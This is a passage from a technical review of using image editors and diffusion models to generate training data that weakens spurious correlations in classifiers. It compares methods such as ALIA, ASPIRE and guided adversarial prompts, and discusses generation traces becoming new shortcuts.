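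In these experiments, which editor worked better depended on the dataset. On iWildCam, the team used partial noising and regeneration. When they switched to InstructPix2Pix with the same settings, accuracy fell to 76.23%, and many images looked airbrushed or had lost most of their original content. On Waterbirds, the noising method produced very poor edits, so they used InstructPix2Pix instead. They advise checking the edits from several methods on one's own dataset.

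### How much do the proposed settings matter?

Dunlap and colleagues compared GPT-4's settings with a single general, human-written prompt, such as "an iNaturalist photo of a { } in nature". The table gives accuracy in percent.

| Source of the edits | Waterbirds | CUB | iWildCam |
|---|---|---|---|
| General prompt | 63.64 ± 1.43 | 71.02 ± 0.47 | 79.92 ± 4.22 |
| GPT-4's settings | 70.22 ± 0.53 | 71.25 ± 0.86 | 82.57 ± 2.19 |
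| GPT-4's settings and filters | 71.40 ± 1.85 | 72.70 ± 0.10 | 84.87 ± 1.92 |

On iWildCam, the general prompt gave about 12 of the 17 points that ALIA gained over the team's baseline. The settings GPT-4 named added fewer than 3 points there, which is within the uncertainty, and almost nothing on CUB. On Waterbirds, where the background is the confound, they added 6.6 points, which is well outside the reported uncertainty. Naming particular settings seems to matter most when the setting is the cause of the problem.

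The comparison is unfair to people, because "in nature" doesn't name a background, and anyone who knew why the classifier was failing would have written "on a lake" and "in a forest".

*Not Just Pretty Pictures* (Yuan, Pinto and colleagues, 2024; first appeared December 2022) trained classifiers on one kind of image, such as photographs, and tested them on others, such as sketches or paintings. It used SDEdit with text prompts to turn the training images into the other kinds. Some prompts were bare templates ("a sketch of an elephant"). A person wrote others after reading the benchmarks' descriptions but without looking at the target images. T5, an older language model, wrote the rest, in two versions.

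Averaged over four benchmarks, ordinary training reached 54.78% and the best older augmentation method reached 55.89%. Training on edited images reached 61.04% with the template prompts, 61.23% with the person's prompts, and 61.24% and 60.84% with the language model's prompts. Editing the images therefore raised the average by about 6 points over ordinary training and about 5 over the older method, while who wrote the prompts changed it by less than half a point.

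Whether the person's or the language model's prompts did better depended on the benchmark. On NICO++, whose contexts have vague names such as "outdoor", the better version of the language model's prompts scored 73.69%, compared with 71.95% for the person's. On PACS, which has photographs, art paintings, cartoons and sketches, the person's prompts scored 77.87%, compared with 76.38% for the language model's. The language model may have helped on NICO++ by making vague names more specific. In both cases, the prompts described the kinds of image on which the classifier would be tested, so neither the person nor the language model had to work out what would change.

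Yuan's team also tested what happens when the editor never produces the kind of image used in the test. Average accuracy on PACS barely changed, from 76.43% to 76.03%, and they conclude that describing the target precisely is unnecessary. But accuracy fell for three of the four kinds of training image. For classifiers trained on photographs, it fell from 62.94% to 57.54%, slightly below the best older method. The average held steady mainly because accuracy rose from 73.78% to 80.60% for classifiers trained on sketches.

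The same study looked at known confounds, using prompts that people wrote. For ImageNet-9, where classifiers rely on backgrounds, the team wrote descriptions of many backgrounds and paired them with the classes at random. All the generative methods reduced this reliance. Overall, the most effective method generated images from text alone. InstructPix2Pix came second for backgrounds and textures, and SDEdit was in the middle. Filtering with CLIP gave no consistent benefit.

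Training on images generated from text alone worked on ImageNet-9 but soon lowered accuracy on CUB, probably because ImageNet-9 has broad classes while CUB has closely related species. A diffusion model can draw a convincing dog, but it may not get the markings of a particular sparrow right. Dunlap and colleagues recommend editing over pure generation for specialized tasks.

### When people already know the confound

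Yadav and colleagues used four prompts for each dataset. The Waterbirds prompts describe a calm ocean, a misty lake, a mountain landscape and a forest floor. The editor edits every training image once with each prompt, so every bird appears on two water and two land backgrounds regardless of its class.

The edits weaken the spurious correlation without removing it, because the original images still contain it. Before editing, waterbirds make up 85% of the birds on water and under 2% of those on land. If every edit succeeds and the originals stay in the training set, those shares become about 30% and 17%, by rough arithmetic from the published counts.

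The researchers then use the edits differently from earlier methods. They first train the network to give similar internal representations to two pictures of the same bird on different backgrounds, then fine-tune it with group DRO. Worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds was 92.5%, against 70.8% for ordinary training.

Most of this improvement doesn't require generated pictures. In the same comparison, group DRO without edits reached 91.6%, and DFR, which retrains only the network's last layer on balanced data, reached 92.3%. The edits were useful only as part of a carefully tuned training procedure. When Yadav's team left out the step that matches representations and ran group DRO on the enlarged training set, accuracy was 89.6%, lower than group DRO without the edits. Changing the learning rates reduced accuracy more, to 85.8%.

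The gain was larger on MetaShift, where the training images show cats indoors and dogs outdoors, and the test images show both on shelves. Worst-group accuracy was 81.7%, compared with 78.3% for the best competing method and 61.3% for ordinary training. On a subset of NICO++ with foxes and wolves, it was 87.4%, about the same as DFR's 87.3%, and both varied by almost 4 points between runs.

Yadav's team designed the prompts to cover the spurious environments in each benchmark, along with some new ones. Three of the four prompts for Waterbirds describe kinds of background already in the dataset. The four prompts for MetaShift mention a bed, a sofa, a bench and a bicycle, the four contexts in its training set. People had thus identified the confound and listed its values before the editor changed any images.

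A high score under these conditions suggests that the editor can produce the named backgrounds while keeping the birds recognizable, and that the network can learn from the edited images. It gives no evidence about whether a proposer would have thought of backgrounds, because the score would have been the same however hard the confound was to find.

For NICO++, the team deliberately left the two test contexts, autumn and dim light, out of the prompts. This is a stricter test, because the classifier has to handle contexts that the editor never generated. But people had already decided to vary backgrounds, so the experiment tests whether varying some backgrounds helps with others, not how anyone would reach that decision.

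To test the proposer, one would keep the editor, the training method and the number of edits the same, and change only the source of the prompts. The confound must also be new to the proposer. This is difficult to ensure with Waterbirds, because so many papers discuss the dataset that a recent language model's training data probably includes descriptions of its confound.

ALIA comes closer to such a test, since GPT-4 worked from captions without a list of backgrounds. But GPT-4 was still prompted for settings, and the editor limits what else the method could use. Dunlap and colleagues expect that attempts to change a bird's pose would usually fail. Rahat and colleagues leave even less to the language model. Each request combines one of 3 kinds of instruction, one of 18 places, and one of 13 seasons or times of day, all from fixed lists. The model expands the 702 possible combinations into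 detailed descriptions. It can add details, such as fluffy white clouds on a sunny morning, but the place and time come from the lists.

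## Does feedback from the trained classifier lead to better edits?

ALIA takes its settings from captions and doesn't check whether they confuse the classifier. Closed-loop methods check this by running the trained classifier on edited images. If a classifier stops recognizing dog sleds when the snow is edited out, it was probably relying on the snow. But it may also fail because the edit damaged the sled, or because the new picture is too odd to matter in practice. A closed-loop method therefore needs a way to identify the mistakes that point to a confound.

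### Removing one thing at a time

Ghosh, Evuru and colleagues (2023), in *ASPIRE*, test the contents of each image separately. LANCE, another method from 2023, uses similar edits only to test classifiers, but ASPIRE also retrains them. It works as follows:

1. The team trains a classifier in the ordinary way and samples training images that it gets right, because these probably contain the confound.
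2. A captioning model describes each image.
3. GPT-4 extracts the foreground objects and the background from the caption, leaves out the class itself, and suggests a contrasting background. For a man with two dogs and a sled in the snow, it lists the man, the dogs and the snow, and suggests a desert.
4. An editor removes one object at a time, and InstructPix2Pix replaces the background. If the classifier now gets the image wrong, whatever the editor changed becomes a suspect.
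5. The team treats the three most frequent suspects in each class as spurious. They use the edited images without these features to adjust how Stable Diffusion represents the class name, then generate new images.
6. They retrain the classifier with the new images added.

For dog sleds, the suspect features were dogs, snowy landscapes and snow. SpurLens's filters would have removed dogs from this list. Some other suspect features are less convincing, such as the keyboard for "space bar". Removing the keyboard from a picture presumably removes the space bar too, so the classifier is right to change its answer. Counting suspect features over many images guards against occasional editing errors, but not against an error that affects a whole class.

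Most of the suspects are things a person would think of, such as hockey players for pucks and pools for swimming caps. As with other caption-based lists, the search can find only what the captions mention.

On Waterbirds, adding ASPIRE's images to ordinary training raised worst-group accuracy from 74.4% to 78.7% but lowered average accuracy from 96.9% to 89.6%. JTT, which adds no images, did better on both measures, with 86.7% and 93.3%. Combining JTT with ASPIRE's images gave the highest worst-group accuracy, 90.2%.

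Worst-group accuracy rose most on Hard ImageNet, the set of 15 classes with strong cues, from 12.6% to 50.1%. The team counted no training images without the cues, and they doubled the size of the training set with about 19,000 generated images. On Waterbirds, they added only 240 images, as many as the rare groups already had. LfF, a training method that gives more weight to the images a deliberately biased model gets wrong, reached 58.8% on Hard ImageNet without any new images.

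Ghosh and colleagues made the Hard ImageNet test set themselves. Three volunteers from their organization collected 750 images, half with the cues and half without. Hard ImageNet's creators had already identified these cues, so the test measures reliance on known cues.

The reported averages do not fit this design. If a classifier correctly classifies 50.1% of the images without cues, its average over the whole test set can't exceed about 75%, but the paper reports 96.5%. The team must have calculated one of these figures differently, perhaps by taking the worst single class as the worst group.

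### More images can strengthen the confound

In the same experiments, Ghosh and colleagues tested two existing ways of generating training images, neither of which tries to remove spurious features. They combined each one with nine training methods on four datasets. Images made with Azizi and colleagues' approach lowered worst-group accuracy and raised average accuracy in all 36 combinations. With ordinary training on CelebA, for example, worst-group accuracy fell from 43.4% to 36.2%, while average accuracy rose from 95.5% to 96.7%.

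Ghosh and colleagues say this happens because a generator produces more images like those it imitates. If most of the blond people in the training set are women, most of those it adds will be women too. Someone who looked only at the average would conclude that the new images had helped.

However, generating images without this kind of guidance can also help. Images made with Gowal and colleagues' method raised worst-group accuracy in 35 of the 36 combinations, though always by less than ASPIRE's images did.

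A more explicit prompt may not keep unwanted objects out of generated images. Stable Diffusion usually drew dogs when prompted for a dog sled, and often did so even when the prompt excluded them. It still sometimes added dogs after ASPIRE's adjustment.

### Searching for prompts by gradient

*Controlled Training Data Generation with Diffusion Models*, by a team in Lausanne, introduces a method called Guided Adversarial Prompts. Without using a list of candidates, the method searches for prompts that lead the generator to make images the classifier gets wrong. In the classification experiments, each prompt consists of five or ten invented words, and each word is a list of numbers. A program calculates how a small change in each number would affect the classifier's error, then adjusts the numbers to increase the error.

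Write f for the classifier, y for the label of a training image, and c_w for a prompt with adjustable numbers w. The generator makes an image x̃ from the label and the prompt. If L is the classifier's error, the program looks for

w* = argmin_w E[ −L(f(x̃), y) + G(x̃, c_w) ],

the value of w that makes the average of the expression in brackets as small as possible. Because of the minus sign, a larger error makes the expression smaller. G is the guidance term. It uses CLIP to measure how far the image or the prompt is from the conditions in which the classifier will have to work. The team must supply either a description of those conditions or some unlabeled pictures of them.

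The error term rewards any image the classifier gets wrong, including one whose label is no longer correct. In the iWildCam experiments, a mask kept the original animal intact, but the generator could still paint an elephant next to a giraffe. This raised the classifier's error because the label was still "giraffe". The team therefore changed the error term to reward uncertainty, which is greatest when the classifier gives all seven classes the same probability. A clearly visible elephant would make the classifier confident, so the new term did not reward adding one.

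A similar problem arose in depth estimation, where a model estimates the distance to every point in an image. The generator is supposed to follow a map of the correct distances, but the search found prompts for which it didn't. The team prevented this by stopping the search early or by applying SDEdit to the original image.

The table gives iWildCam accuracy in percent for two kinds of image classifier, a ResNet and a vision transformer (ViT).

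| Source of the added images | ResNet | ViT |
|---|---|---|
| Plain prompt | 72.94 | 73.07 |
| Guided prompts found with the ResNet | 83.97 | 72.61 |
| Guided prompts found with the ViT | 83.87 | 77.21 |

The team concludes that feedback from a classifier produces data that suits that classifier. This holds for the ViT, which gained nothing from the ResNet's prompts. But the ResNet did almost equally well with either set of prompts, so its 11-point gain doesn't depend on targeting its own weaknesses.

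The guided prompts also used more information about the test than the plain prompt did, namely 64 unlabeled pictures from each of four combinations of test location and time of day. ALIA's unfiltered edits, which also drew on the test locations, came within 1.5 points of the ResNet's best result, so much of the gain may come from information about those locations. Feedback made a clearer difference when fewer images were generated. Accuracy then fell by 9 points for ALIA's prompts but by only 1 to 3 points for the prompts found with feedback.

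### Which mistakes matter?

The search can also run without the guidance term, using only the classifier's errors. The Lausanne team tried this on the harder version of Waterbirds used for ALIA, where the correlation is perfect. With few added images, the purely adversarial prompts did about as well as the plain prompt "nature", but they did worse as the team added more.

The classifier got the adversarial images wrong, but they looked unlike anything in the test set. A classifier that relies on backgrounds will fail on landbirds over water, and on birds in strange colours and styles that no photographer would produce. The error term doesn't distinguish between these failures. Only someone who knows how people will use the classifier can say that lake and forest backgrounds matter more than strange styles.

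With guidance, the search produced mostly landbirds on water and waterbirds on land, the two combinations missing from the training set. The guidance was a single target for both classes, made by averaging the seven settings from ALIA, an open-loop method. Feedback from the classifier, through the error term, then favoured water for landbirds and land for waterbirds. ALIA itself puts both classes in the same settings, so many of its images repeat combinations that the classifier already handles.

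Purely adversarial prompts are more useful when the aim is general robustness. The team tested one depth estimation model on pictures with many kinds of distortion, such as blur and fog. Its error was 4.93 without added images, 5.03 with images from the plain prompt "room", and 4.36 with images from adversarial prompts. Adding SDEdit reduced the error to 4.20. But two older augmentation methods that don't use diffusion models reached 4.15 and 4.24, so searching for adversarial prompts had no clear advantage over them.

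Repeating the cycle of search, generation and retraining eight times gave about the same final result as a single round with the same total number of prompts and images. The first of the eight rounds brought the largest improvement.

Gradient search can produce variations that nobody asked for. Some of the guided iWildCam images showed animals that blended into the grass, an effect the team calls camouflage, which wasn't in ALIA's prompts for iWildCam. However, the invented words are only numbers, so a person still has to look at the images and work out what they have in common.

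### Keeping the background and changing the object

Most methods for editing backgrounds keep the object and require knowing what to put behind it. Replacing the object and keeping the background removes this requirement. For example, replacing the cat in a picture with a dog weakens the link between that background and cats, even if nobody knows which part of the background was misleading.

*Focusing Image Generation to Mitigate Spurious Correlations* (Li, Nie and colleagues, 2024) starts from training images that the classifier gets wrong. For example, the classifier might call a dog on a bed a cat. An attention map, which estimates how much each part of an image contributed to the answer, may highlight the bed. Stable Diffusion then repaints everything except the highlighted region from the correct label, producing another dog with the same bed. To cover different confounds, the researchers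 group similar mistakes and sample from each group.

On Waterbirds, this method raised worst-group accuracy from 68.8% to 77.9%. Generating new versions of the same images without attention maps raised it to 73.5%, so the maps account for about half of the gain. On CelebA, the paper's text reports a gain of 9.7 points, but its table shows a rise from 45.6% to 69.6%, which is 24 points.

The method needs mistakes on the training set to start from. Sagawa and colleagues' network classified nearly every Waterbirds training image correctly, so it would have left few mistakes to use. If the correlation is perfect, there may be no mistakes at all.

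*Leveraging Text-to-Image Generation for Handling Spurious Correlation* (Yazdan Parast, Azam and Akhtar, 2025) starts instead from images on which the classifier has the lowest error, since these usually follow the spurious correlation. A segmentation model finds the object from a general name such as "bird" or "animal", and Stable Diffusion replaces it with one from the other class. The method keeps an edited image only if the original classifier's confidence in the old class has fallen below the training average and the repainted area contributes enough to the score for the new class.

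Like ALIA's confidence filter, this check could discard correct counterexamples, because the new bird would not change the output of a classifier that uses only the background. But filtering helped on all three datasets, raising worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds from 91.28% to 93.0%. One reason may be that many of the edits were poor. On MetaShift, the program discarded about three-quarters of the cats it had painted over dogs, because many of the dogs were tiny or missing from the picture.

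Ordinary training reached 74.6%, so the gain to 93.0% is much larger than ASPIRE's. But DFR reached 92.9% without generating images, using a validation set with group labels. Worst-group accuracy also depended on how many example images the team used to teach Stable Diffusion what each class looks like. It was 89.9% with 20 examples, 93% with 30 and 90.3% with 40, so the 93.0% comes from a favourable setting. The team preferred examples from the rare groups, and choosing those reliably requires knowing something about the confound.

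### Asking a teacher about each edit

*Mitigating Clever Hans Strategies in Image Classifiers through Generating Counterexamples* (Bender, Delzer et al., 2025) uses a diffusion-based program to edit images and a teacher to check their labels. (Clever Hans was a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reacting to its questioner's body language.) The program changes an image as little as it can until the classifier switches to another class. The teacher then compares the two versions and decides whether the feature that defines the class has changed. If it hasn't, the new image joins the training set with the original image's label.

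Suppose the classifier changes its answer from "blond" to "not blond" when the program removes a woman's make-up. The teacher sees that her hair is still blond, so the image keeps the label "blond". The teacher doesn't need to have suspected make-up beforehand, or even name it. Make-up appears in Bender and colleagues' example images, although they describe the dataset's confound as gender.

This approach can also expose factors such as size, which are neither objects nor backgrounds. One of the team's datasets contains microscope images of rat ovarian follicles. The classifier should distinguish two stages of growth by the layers of cells around the egg, but larger follicles are usually at the later stage, so it could use size instead. An attention map would highlight the follicle in either case. Before retraining, the program changed the classifier's answer by altering the follicle's size,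 but afterwards it had to alter the cells. This confirms that the method can expose such a factor, though it isn't an independent discovery, because the team had already noticed the size problem in a preliminary analysis.

Average accuracy over the four groups rose from 65.9% to 83.9% on the follicles and from 51.1% to 94.5% on an artificial dataset of squares. The method also worked when the spurious correlation was perfect, because it generates the missing combinations.

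Most of these results depend on an unusually well-informed teacher, a second network that the team had trained on data without the artificial spurious correlation. Anyone who had such a network could use it in place of the classifier. Bender and colleagues also tested a human teacher on the squares and found a clear improvement, though smaller than with the network. When the teacher answered at random, the classifier did no better than chance. The program that makes the changes was equally important. On a dataset of cancer images, accuracy rose from 55.3% to 78.7% with the team's preferred program, but three alternatives brought no improvement.

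### What each method needs beforehand

None of these methods starts from the trained classifier alone. The table lists the main additional information that each one used.

| Source | Additional information |
|---|---|
| Ghosh and colleagues | Captions that mention the confound, and group labels to set the number of added images on three datasets |
| *Controlled Training Data Generation with Diffusion Models* | A description or unlabeled pictures of the test conditions, for the guided version |
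| Li and colleagues | Training images that the classifier gets wrong |
| Yazdan Parast and colleagues | A name for the object to replace, 20 to 40 example images per class, and group labels for validation |
| Bender and colleagues | A teacher who can tell whether the true class has changed |

Feedback helps most with two of the four conditions for useful variation: naming the factor and making it independent of the label. It helps people name the factor by narrowing a long list to the factors that affect the classifier, or by producing examples from which a person can recognize a factor. It helps with independence by showing which combinations of factor and label are missing, such as landbirds on water.

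Feedback from the classifier does not let a generator make edits it couldn't already make. It can also make it harder to keep labels correct, because a search for examples the classifier gets wrong will find mislabeled examples as well as ones that reveal confounds. The methods therefore use something other than the classifier's errors, such as a mask or a teacher, to preserve the labels.

A factor that never varies in the data is much harder to find. Suppose a dataset contains only daytime pictures, but the classifier will have to work at night. The captions would rarely mention daylight, so nothing would prompt ASPIRE to remove it. The training set would contain no mistakes caused by darkness for Li and colleagues' method to use, and Yazdan Parast and colleagues' method would keep the daylight along with the rest of the background. Bender and colleagues' program could darken a picture only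 if its generator could make dark pictures and darkness changed the classifier's answer.

Gradient search might produce night scenes, because Stable Diffusion was trained on far more than one dataset. On iWildCam, the purely adversarial prompts produced snowy backgrounds, although the target pictures showed grass. But the program could not determine from the classifier's errors alone that darkness mattered more than snow. Someone would have to tell it that the cameras will run at night.

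## When do traces of generation become a new shortcut?

Filling gaps in a training set with generated images adds a new factor, whether an image is real or generated. A list of confounds based on the original images would not include this factor, because it appears only when generated images are added. A network can pick up on it through *generation traces*, which are detectable signs that a generative model made or edited an image, text or environment. A trace may be a faint pattern in the pixels, a typical style or an error such as a dog with three toes.

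Traces do no harm if they are unrelated to the label. But people usually generate images for the rare groups, such as waterbirds on land, so the traces appear only with some combinations of class and background.

### An example with 380 birds

Suppose a training set has 100 real waterbirds, 95 of them on water, and 100 real landbirds, 95 of them on land. To balance it, the designers add 90 generated images to each of the two rare groups.

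| | Real, on water | Generated, on water | Real, on land | Generated, on land |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 95 | 0 | 5 | 90 |
| Landbirds | 5 | 90 | 95 | 0 |

Each background now has 95 birds of each class, and half of the generated images show waterbirds, so neither the background nor whether an image is generated predicts the class on its own. Together, they almost determine it. A network could predict the class that matches the background in real images and the other class in generated ones, so that generated water means "landbird" and generated land means "waterbird". This rule gets 370 of the 380 training images right (97.4%) without using the bird. In the original 200 images, the background alone gave 190 right answers (95%), so the new shortcut fits the training data slightly better than the old one did.

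The rule scores 50% on real photographs when all four groups are equally common. Like the old shortcut, it gets every photograph right in the two groups that were common in the training data and every photograph wrong in the two that were rare.

A network may not learn this rule, because neither clue helps by itself and a rule that combines two clues is often harder to learn than a rule that uses one. Whether it does depends largely on how visible the traces are and how hard the birds are to tell apart.

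The designers could instead spread the 180 generated images evenly, 45 to each group. Then the background is unrelated to the class among the generated images, but it still predicts the class among the real ones. Over the whole set, it predicts the class correctly for 280 of 380 images, or 74%.

### What the theorem covers

Qraitem, Saenko and Plummer (2023), in *From Fake to Real*, prove that no choice of added images avoids the problem completely. Write Y for the class, B for the background and G for the source of the image, real or generated. Suppose that one class has more real images with background b than with background b′, and that another class has more with b′ than with b. Then, however many generated images someone adds to the dataset,

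P(Y | B, G) ≠ P(Y).

In other words, the background and the source together always carry some information about the class.

The bird example shows why. Let T₁ be the total number of waterbirds after the additions and T₂ the total number of landbirds. If the class were independent of background and source, real images on water would make up the same share of both classes, and so would real images on land:

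95/T₁ = 5/T₂ and 5/T₁ = 95/T₂.

The first equation requires T₁ to be 19 times T₂, and the second requires T₂ to be 19 times T₁. Generated images change only these totals, so no number of them can satisfy both equations.

The theorem is about counts, so it doesn't show how strongly a trained network will use the combination. A network can use the combination only if it can tell real images from generated ones. Otherwise, only the background would matter, which is balanced in the set of 380.

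The theorem also assumes that all the real images stay in the training set. The designers could instead replace 90 real images in each common group with generated ones. Every group would then have 5 real and 90 generated images, and the class would be independent of both background and source. But the designers would lose 180 of their 200 real images.

### Putting every image through the same editor

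If a training set contains only images that have passed through the same editor, every image has traces, so a model can't use their presence to tell one class from another. In Waterbirds, for example, Sagawa and colleagues pasted every bird onto a new background, so the cut edges appear in all four groups.

This works only if the traces are equally strong in every group. Replacing a forest with a lake changes more of a picture than replacing one lake with another, and an editor may fail more often on unusual combinations. Yadav and colleagues largely avoid this by editing every bird onto the same four backgrounds, but they also keep the unedited originals.

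A classifier trained only on generated or edited images also has to work on real photographs later. In one of Qraitem's experiments, training on generated images alone gave a worst-group accuracy of 51.2%, and further training on real images raised it to 72.6%. The gap can be much smaller when the generated images resemble the dataset. Basu, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Harnessing Diffusion-Generated Synthetic Images for Fair Image Classification*, trained classifiers for Waterbirds on generated images alone. Worst-group accuracy was 65.4% with images from ordinary Stable Diffusion and 87.4% with images from versions fine-tuned on clusters of the dataset's own images. In the fine-tuned case, training on the real images afterwards added less than a percentage point. Both teams generated whole images from text. Training on edited photographs that keep the original bird might reduce accuracy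 less.

A milder option is to give the originals some of the editor's marks without changing their content. Stable Diffusion compresses an image before working on it and reconstructs it afterwards, and a program can do both without editing the image in between. *Reduce the Artifacts Bias for More Generalizable AI-Generated Image Detection* (2026) uses such reconstructions for a different purpose, to make fake images with the same content and size as real ones. Reconstructed originals would share the edited images' compression marks, but not any marks left by removing noise.

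### Do current generators leave usable traces?

The clearest recent evidence comes from *Breaking the Synthetic-Real Domain Shortcut for Training-Free Generative Replay-based Class Incremental Learning* (2026), which studies networks that learn new classes in batches without keeping the old images. A generator supplies pictures of the old classes, so every real image in the training set belongs to a new class. The source of an image is therefore a strong clue to its class.

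The network learned to associate real images with new classes. When tested on real images of old classes, it assigned most of them to the latest batch, although it could still tell classes within a batch apart. A better generator hardly helped. On CIFAR-100, a set of small images in 100 classes, average accuracy was 33.27% with images from Qwen-Image, a 2025 generator, and 32.65% with images from Stable Diffusion 1.5, a much older one. Mixing images from the two generators raised accuracy to about 39%.

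The team then compared real and generated images of the same new classes to find how the network's internal representations of them differed, and suppressed those differences. This and a further adjustment raised accuracy to 69.73%, so the generated images had already been informative enough. CIFAR images are only 32 by 32 pixels, too small to preserve much fine detail, so the traces may have been differences in style or composition.

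This result shows that a network will use traces when they are a useful clue by themselves, but not that it will combine them with backgrounds, as in the bird example.

A ready-made detector's failure to spot generated images is weak evidence that their traces are harmless. *A Benchmark Dataset for MLLM-Generated Image Detection* (2026) reports that existing detectors do worse on pictures from GPT Image2 and Nano Banana2 than on older test sets, but those detectors have to recognize generators they weren't trained on. According to *GenSyn10* (2026), each family of generators leaves a different signature, and *Supervised Contrastive Learning for Few-Shot AI-Generated Image Detection and Attribution* (2025) cites work in which detectors became much less accurate when the generator's architecture was unfamiliar. A classifier trained on a mixture has an easier task, because it sees hundreds or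 thousands of images from the generator it needs to recognize. A ready-made detector's success may not last either, since, as *AIGI-26* (2026) points out, benchmark scores reflect the versions of generators available when the benchmark was built.

Poor results from generated images don't always come from traces. In *Personalized Generative Models for Contextual Debiasing*, Liang, Tureci and colleagues (2026) balanced a dataset of objects in different contexts with 229,000 generated images. Worst-group accuracy was 35.0% without generated images and 33.5% with images from plain text prompts, a difference well within the uncertainty. With images generated to look like the dataset, it was 49.2%. An earlier method also reached 49.2% with the same plain prompts, by steering the generator towards images that a classifier was uncertain about. Obvious traces could explain why the plain images didn't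 help, but those images may simply have taught the network little.

### Generated images first, real images second

Qraitem's team first trains a network only on generated images, with the same number for every combination of class and confound, and then fine-tunes it on the real images. Each stage uses images from only one source, so the network can't use the source to predict the label within either stage.

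They tested this on two sets of faces and on SpuCo Animals, which has big and small dogs, indoors or outdoors, and waterbirds and landbirds. They varied the strength of the spurious correlation from 90% or 95% to 99.9%, and used the same number of generated images for each method. The table gives worst-group accuracy on SpuCo Animals in percent, averaged over these strengths.

| Training | Real test images | Generated test images |
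|---|---|---|
| Real images only | 30.6 | Not reported |
| Mixture, with generated images filling the rare groups | 59.5 | 68.7 |
| Mixture, with generated images spread evenly | 48.9 | 80.7 |
| Real images first, then generated | 59.6 | Not reported |
| Generated images first, then real | 72.6 | 89.2 |

The result for the evenly spread images fits the arithmetic of the bird example. If a network could tell the sources apart, the background would help it classify real images but not generated ones. Worst-group accuracy was in fact 32 points lower on real images. Generated images may also be easier to classify in general, but average accuracy over the groups differed by only 14 points.

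Training on either mixture still worked much better than training on real images alone. So the traces reduced the benefit of the generated images but didn't eliminate it, at least on this dataset.

Some of the gain from the two-stage method has nothing to do with traces or balance. On a set of celebrity faces, where the label was smiling and the confound was gender, worst-group accuracy was 58.9% without generated images. It was 69.6% when the generated images copied the imbalance of the real ones, and 82.3% when they were balanced. Almost half of the gain therefore came from images that didn't correct the imbalance. With prompts that didn't mention gender, accuracy was 77.6%, so naming the confound added about five points in this experiment.

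The second stage can undo the first, because the real images still contain the spurious correlation. Qraitem and colleagues therefore also combined their method with remedies such as group DRO, which added about three points. When Basu and colleagues ran the method, its worst-group accuracy was higher than ordinary training's in four of six settings but lower in the other two. On a version of CelebA with a 99.9% correlation, for example, it was 22.8%, compared with 31.7% for ordinary training. They argue that fine-tuning the whole network on biased data requires careful tuning, so they retrain only its last layer on the real images.

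Basu's team also compared mixing with two-stage training, using the same generator. Combining real and generated images into one balanced set, as in the bird example, gave a worst-group accuracy of 79.1% on Waterbirds, while two stages gave 88.1%. On CelebA, mixing gave 46.7%, no better than the 47.8% from ordinary training without generated images, while two stages gave 84.1%. Traces are a likely reason for the difference, but they may not account for all of it, because freezing most of the network during the second stage also protects it from the bias in the real images.

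### Using the known origin of each pixel

When a program edits an image, it can record which parts it changed. Nagano, Fujii and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Synthetic Data via Provenance-Based Input Gradient Guidance*, use this information to discourage a network from relying on the edited parts. With ALIA's edits, the method works as follows:

1. A program compares the original and edited images pixel by pixel.
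2. It chooses a threshold automatically. Pixels that changed more than this count as edited (M = 0), and the others count as the object (M = 1).
3. During training, it calculates the gradient at each pixel, which measures how much the score for the correct class would change if that pixel changed slightly.
4. It adds a penalty for gradients in the edited area.

If L_cls is the ordinary classification error, f_y the score for the correct class and x the edited image, the network minimizes

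L = L_cls + α ‖(1 − M) ⊙ ∇ₓ f_y(x)‖².

The symbol ⊙ means multiplication pixel by pixel, so the penalty ignores the object. The number α sets its strength.

Adding the penalty to ALIA raised accuracy from 71.4% to 80.7% on the version of Waterbirds with a perfect correlation. The gains were much smaller on CUB (71.7% to 72.0%) and iWildCam (83.5% to 84.4%), where backgrounds are less misleading. This suggests that the penalty works mainly by making the network ignore the background, which would help even if the edits left no traces. The experiment doesn't separate this effect from any benefit of ignoring the traces.

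Nagano and colleagues acknowledge that many of their masks were inaccurate and included leftover background. Moderate errors did little harm, though. Enlarging or shrinking the object area by 30% lowered accuracy on Waterbirds by less than one point.

The penalty can't remove traces from the object itself. InstructPix2Pix, which made ALIA's Waterbirds edits, regenerates the whole picture, so even a bird that looks unchanged may have faint traces. If these stay below the threshold, the network can still use them.

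### Timestamps and file formats

Sometimes the real images have the telltale mark. Many of the iWildCam photographs have a timestamp or watermark from the camera, while images generated from text usually don't. Dunlap and colleagues cropped the top and bottom of every image before training so that a classifier couldn't use the timestamp to recognize real photographs.

Cropping worked here because the marks were visible, near the edge and irrelevant to the animals. Other differences are easier to miss. *Reduce the Artifacts Bias for More Generalizable AI-Generated Image Detection* lists image size, shape, compression format and earlier processing among the features that can separate real from fake images in a dataset. Designers can remove most of these differences by resizing and saving all the images, real and fake, in the same way before training.

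### Text and environments

The same arithmetic applies to text. In MNLI, the dataset of sentence pairs, pairs that contain the word "never" are more likely to be contradictions. Suppose the designers have a language model write many pairs that contain "never" but aren't contradictions. A classifier could learn to recognize the model's habits of wording and treat "never" as a sign of contradiction only in human prose. It would then make the same mistakes on sentences that people write. If the language model rewrote every pair, including the contradictions, its habits would be less informative.

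Rewriting can also distort the results of a test such as Ravuru and Srivastava's, in which a language model removes a pattern from a text. A second rewrite that keeps the pattern would show how much of any change in the classifier's answer comes from the rewriting itself.

For agents, the trace could be anything typical of generated levels, such as their colours or the width of their platforms, even if the code has no faults. CoinRun's designers could, for example, keep their original levels, with the coin at the right-hand end, and have a language model write new ones with the coin elsewhere. An agent could then learn to look for the coin in levels with the new style and run to the right in all the others. It would earn full reward throughout training, but miss a moved coin in a level with the old style. Langosco and colleagues avoided this problem by moving the coin within CoinRun's own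 levels, so a level's style did not predict where the coin would be.

These cases are hypothetical, but they suggest a simple precaution for both text and environments, which is to use the language model to produce examples with the old correlation as well as examples that break it.

### Checks to run

A designer can look for this problem before and after training:

1. Count the images for each combination of class, factor and source, and work out how well the best rule based on factor and source alone would do. This needs no training, and in the bird example it would reveal the 97.4% immediately.

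2. Train a detector to tell real from generated images within each class, and test it on images it hasn't seen. The backgrounds must match too. Among the 190 waterbirds in the example, a detector could get 185 right just by calling every bird on land "generated". The designer should therefore generate some extra waterbirds on water and compare those with the real ones. *REALIS* (2026), a dataset for studying detection, follows a similar principle by basing each prompt on a particular real image, so that detectors can't rely on subject matter. If a detector with the same architecture as the classifier scores close to 50%, the classifier will probably have trouble using the traces as well.

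3. Test whether the trained classifier uses the traces, by passing real test images through the editor without changing their content. If this merely damages the birds, accuracy should fall in every group. If the classifier has learned the rule from the bird example, accuracy should fall in the common groups and rise in the rare ones, because the traces reverse its answers.

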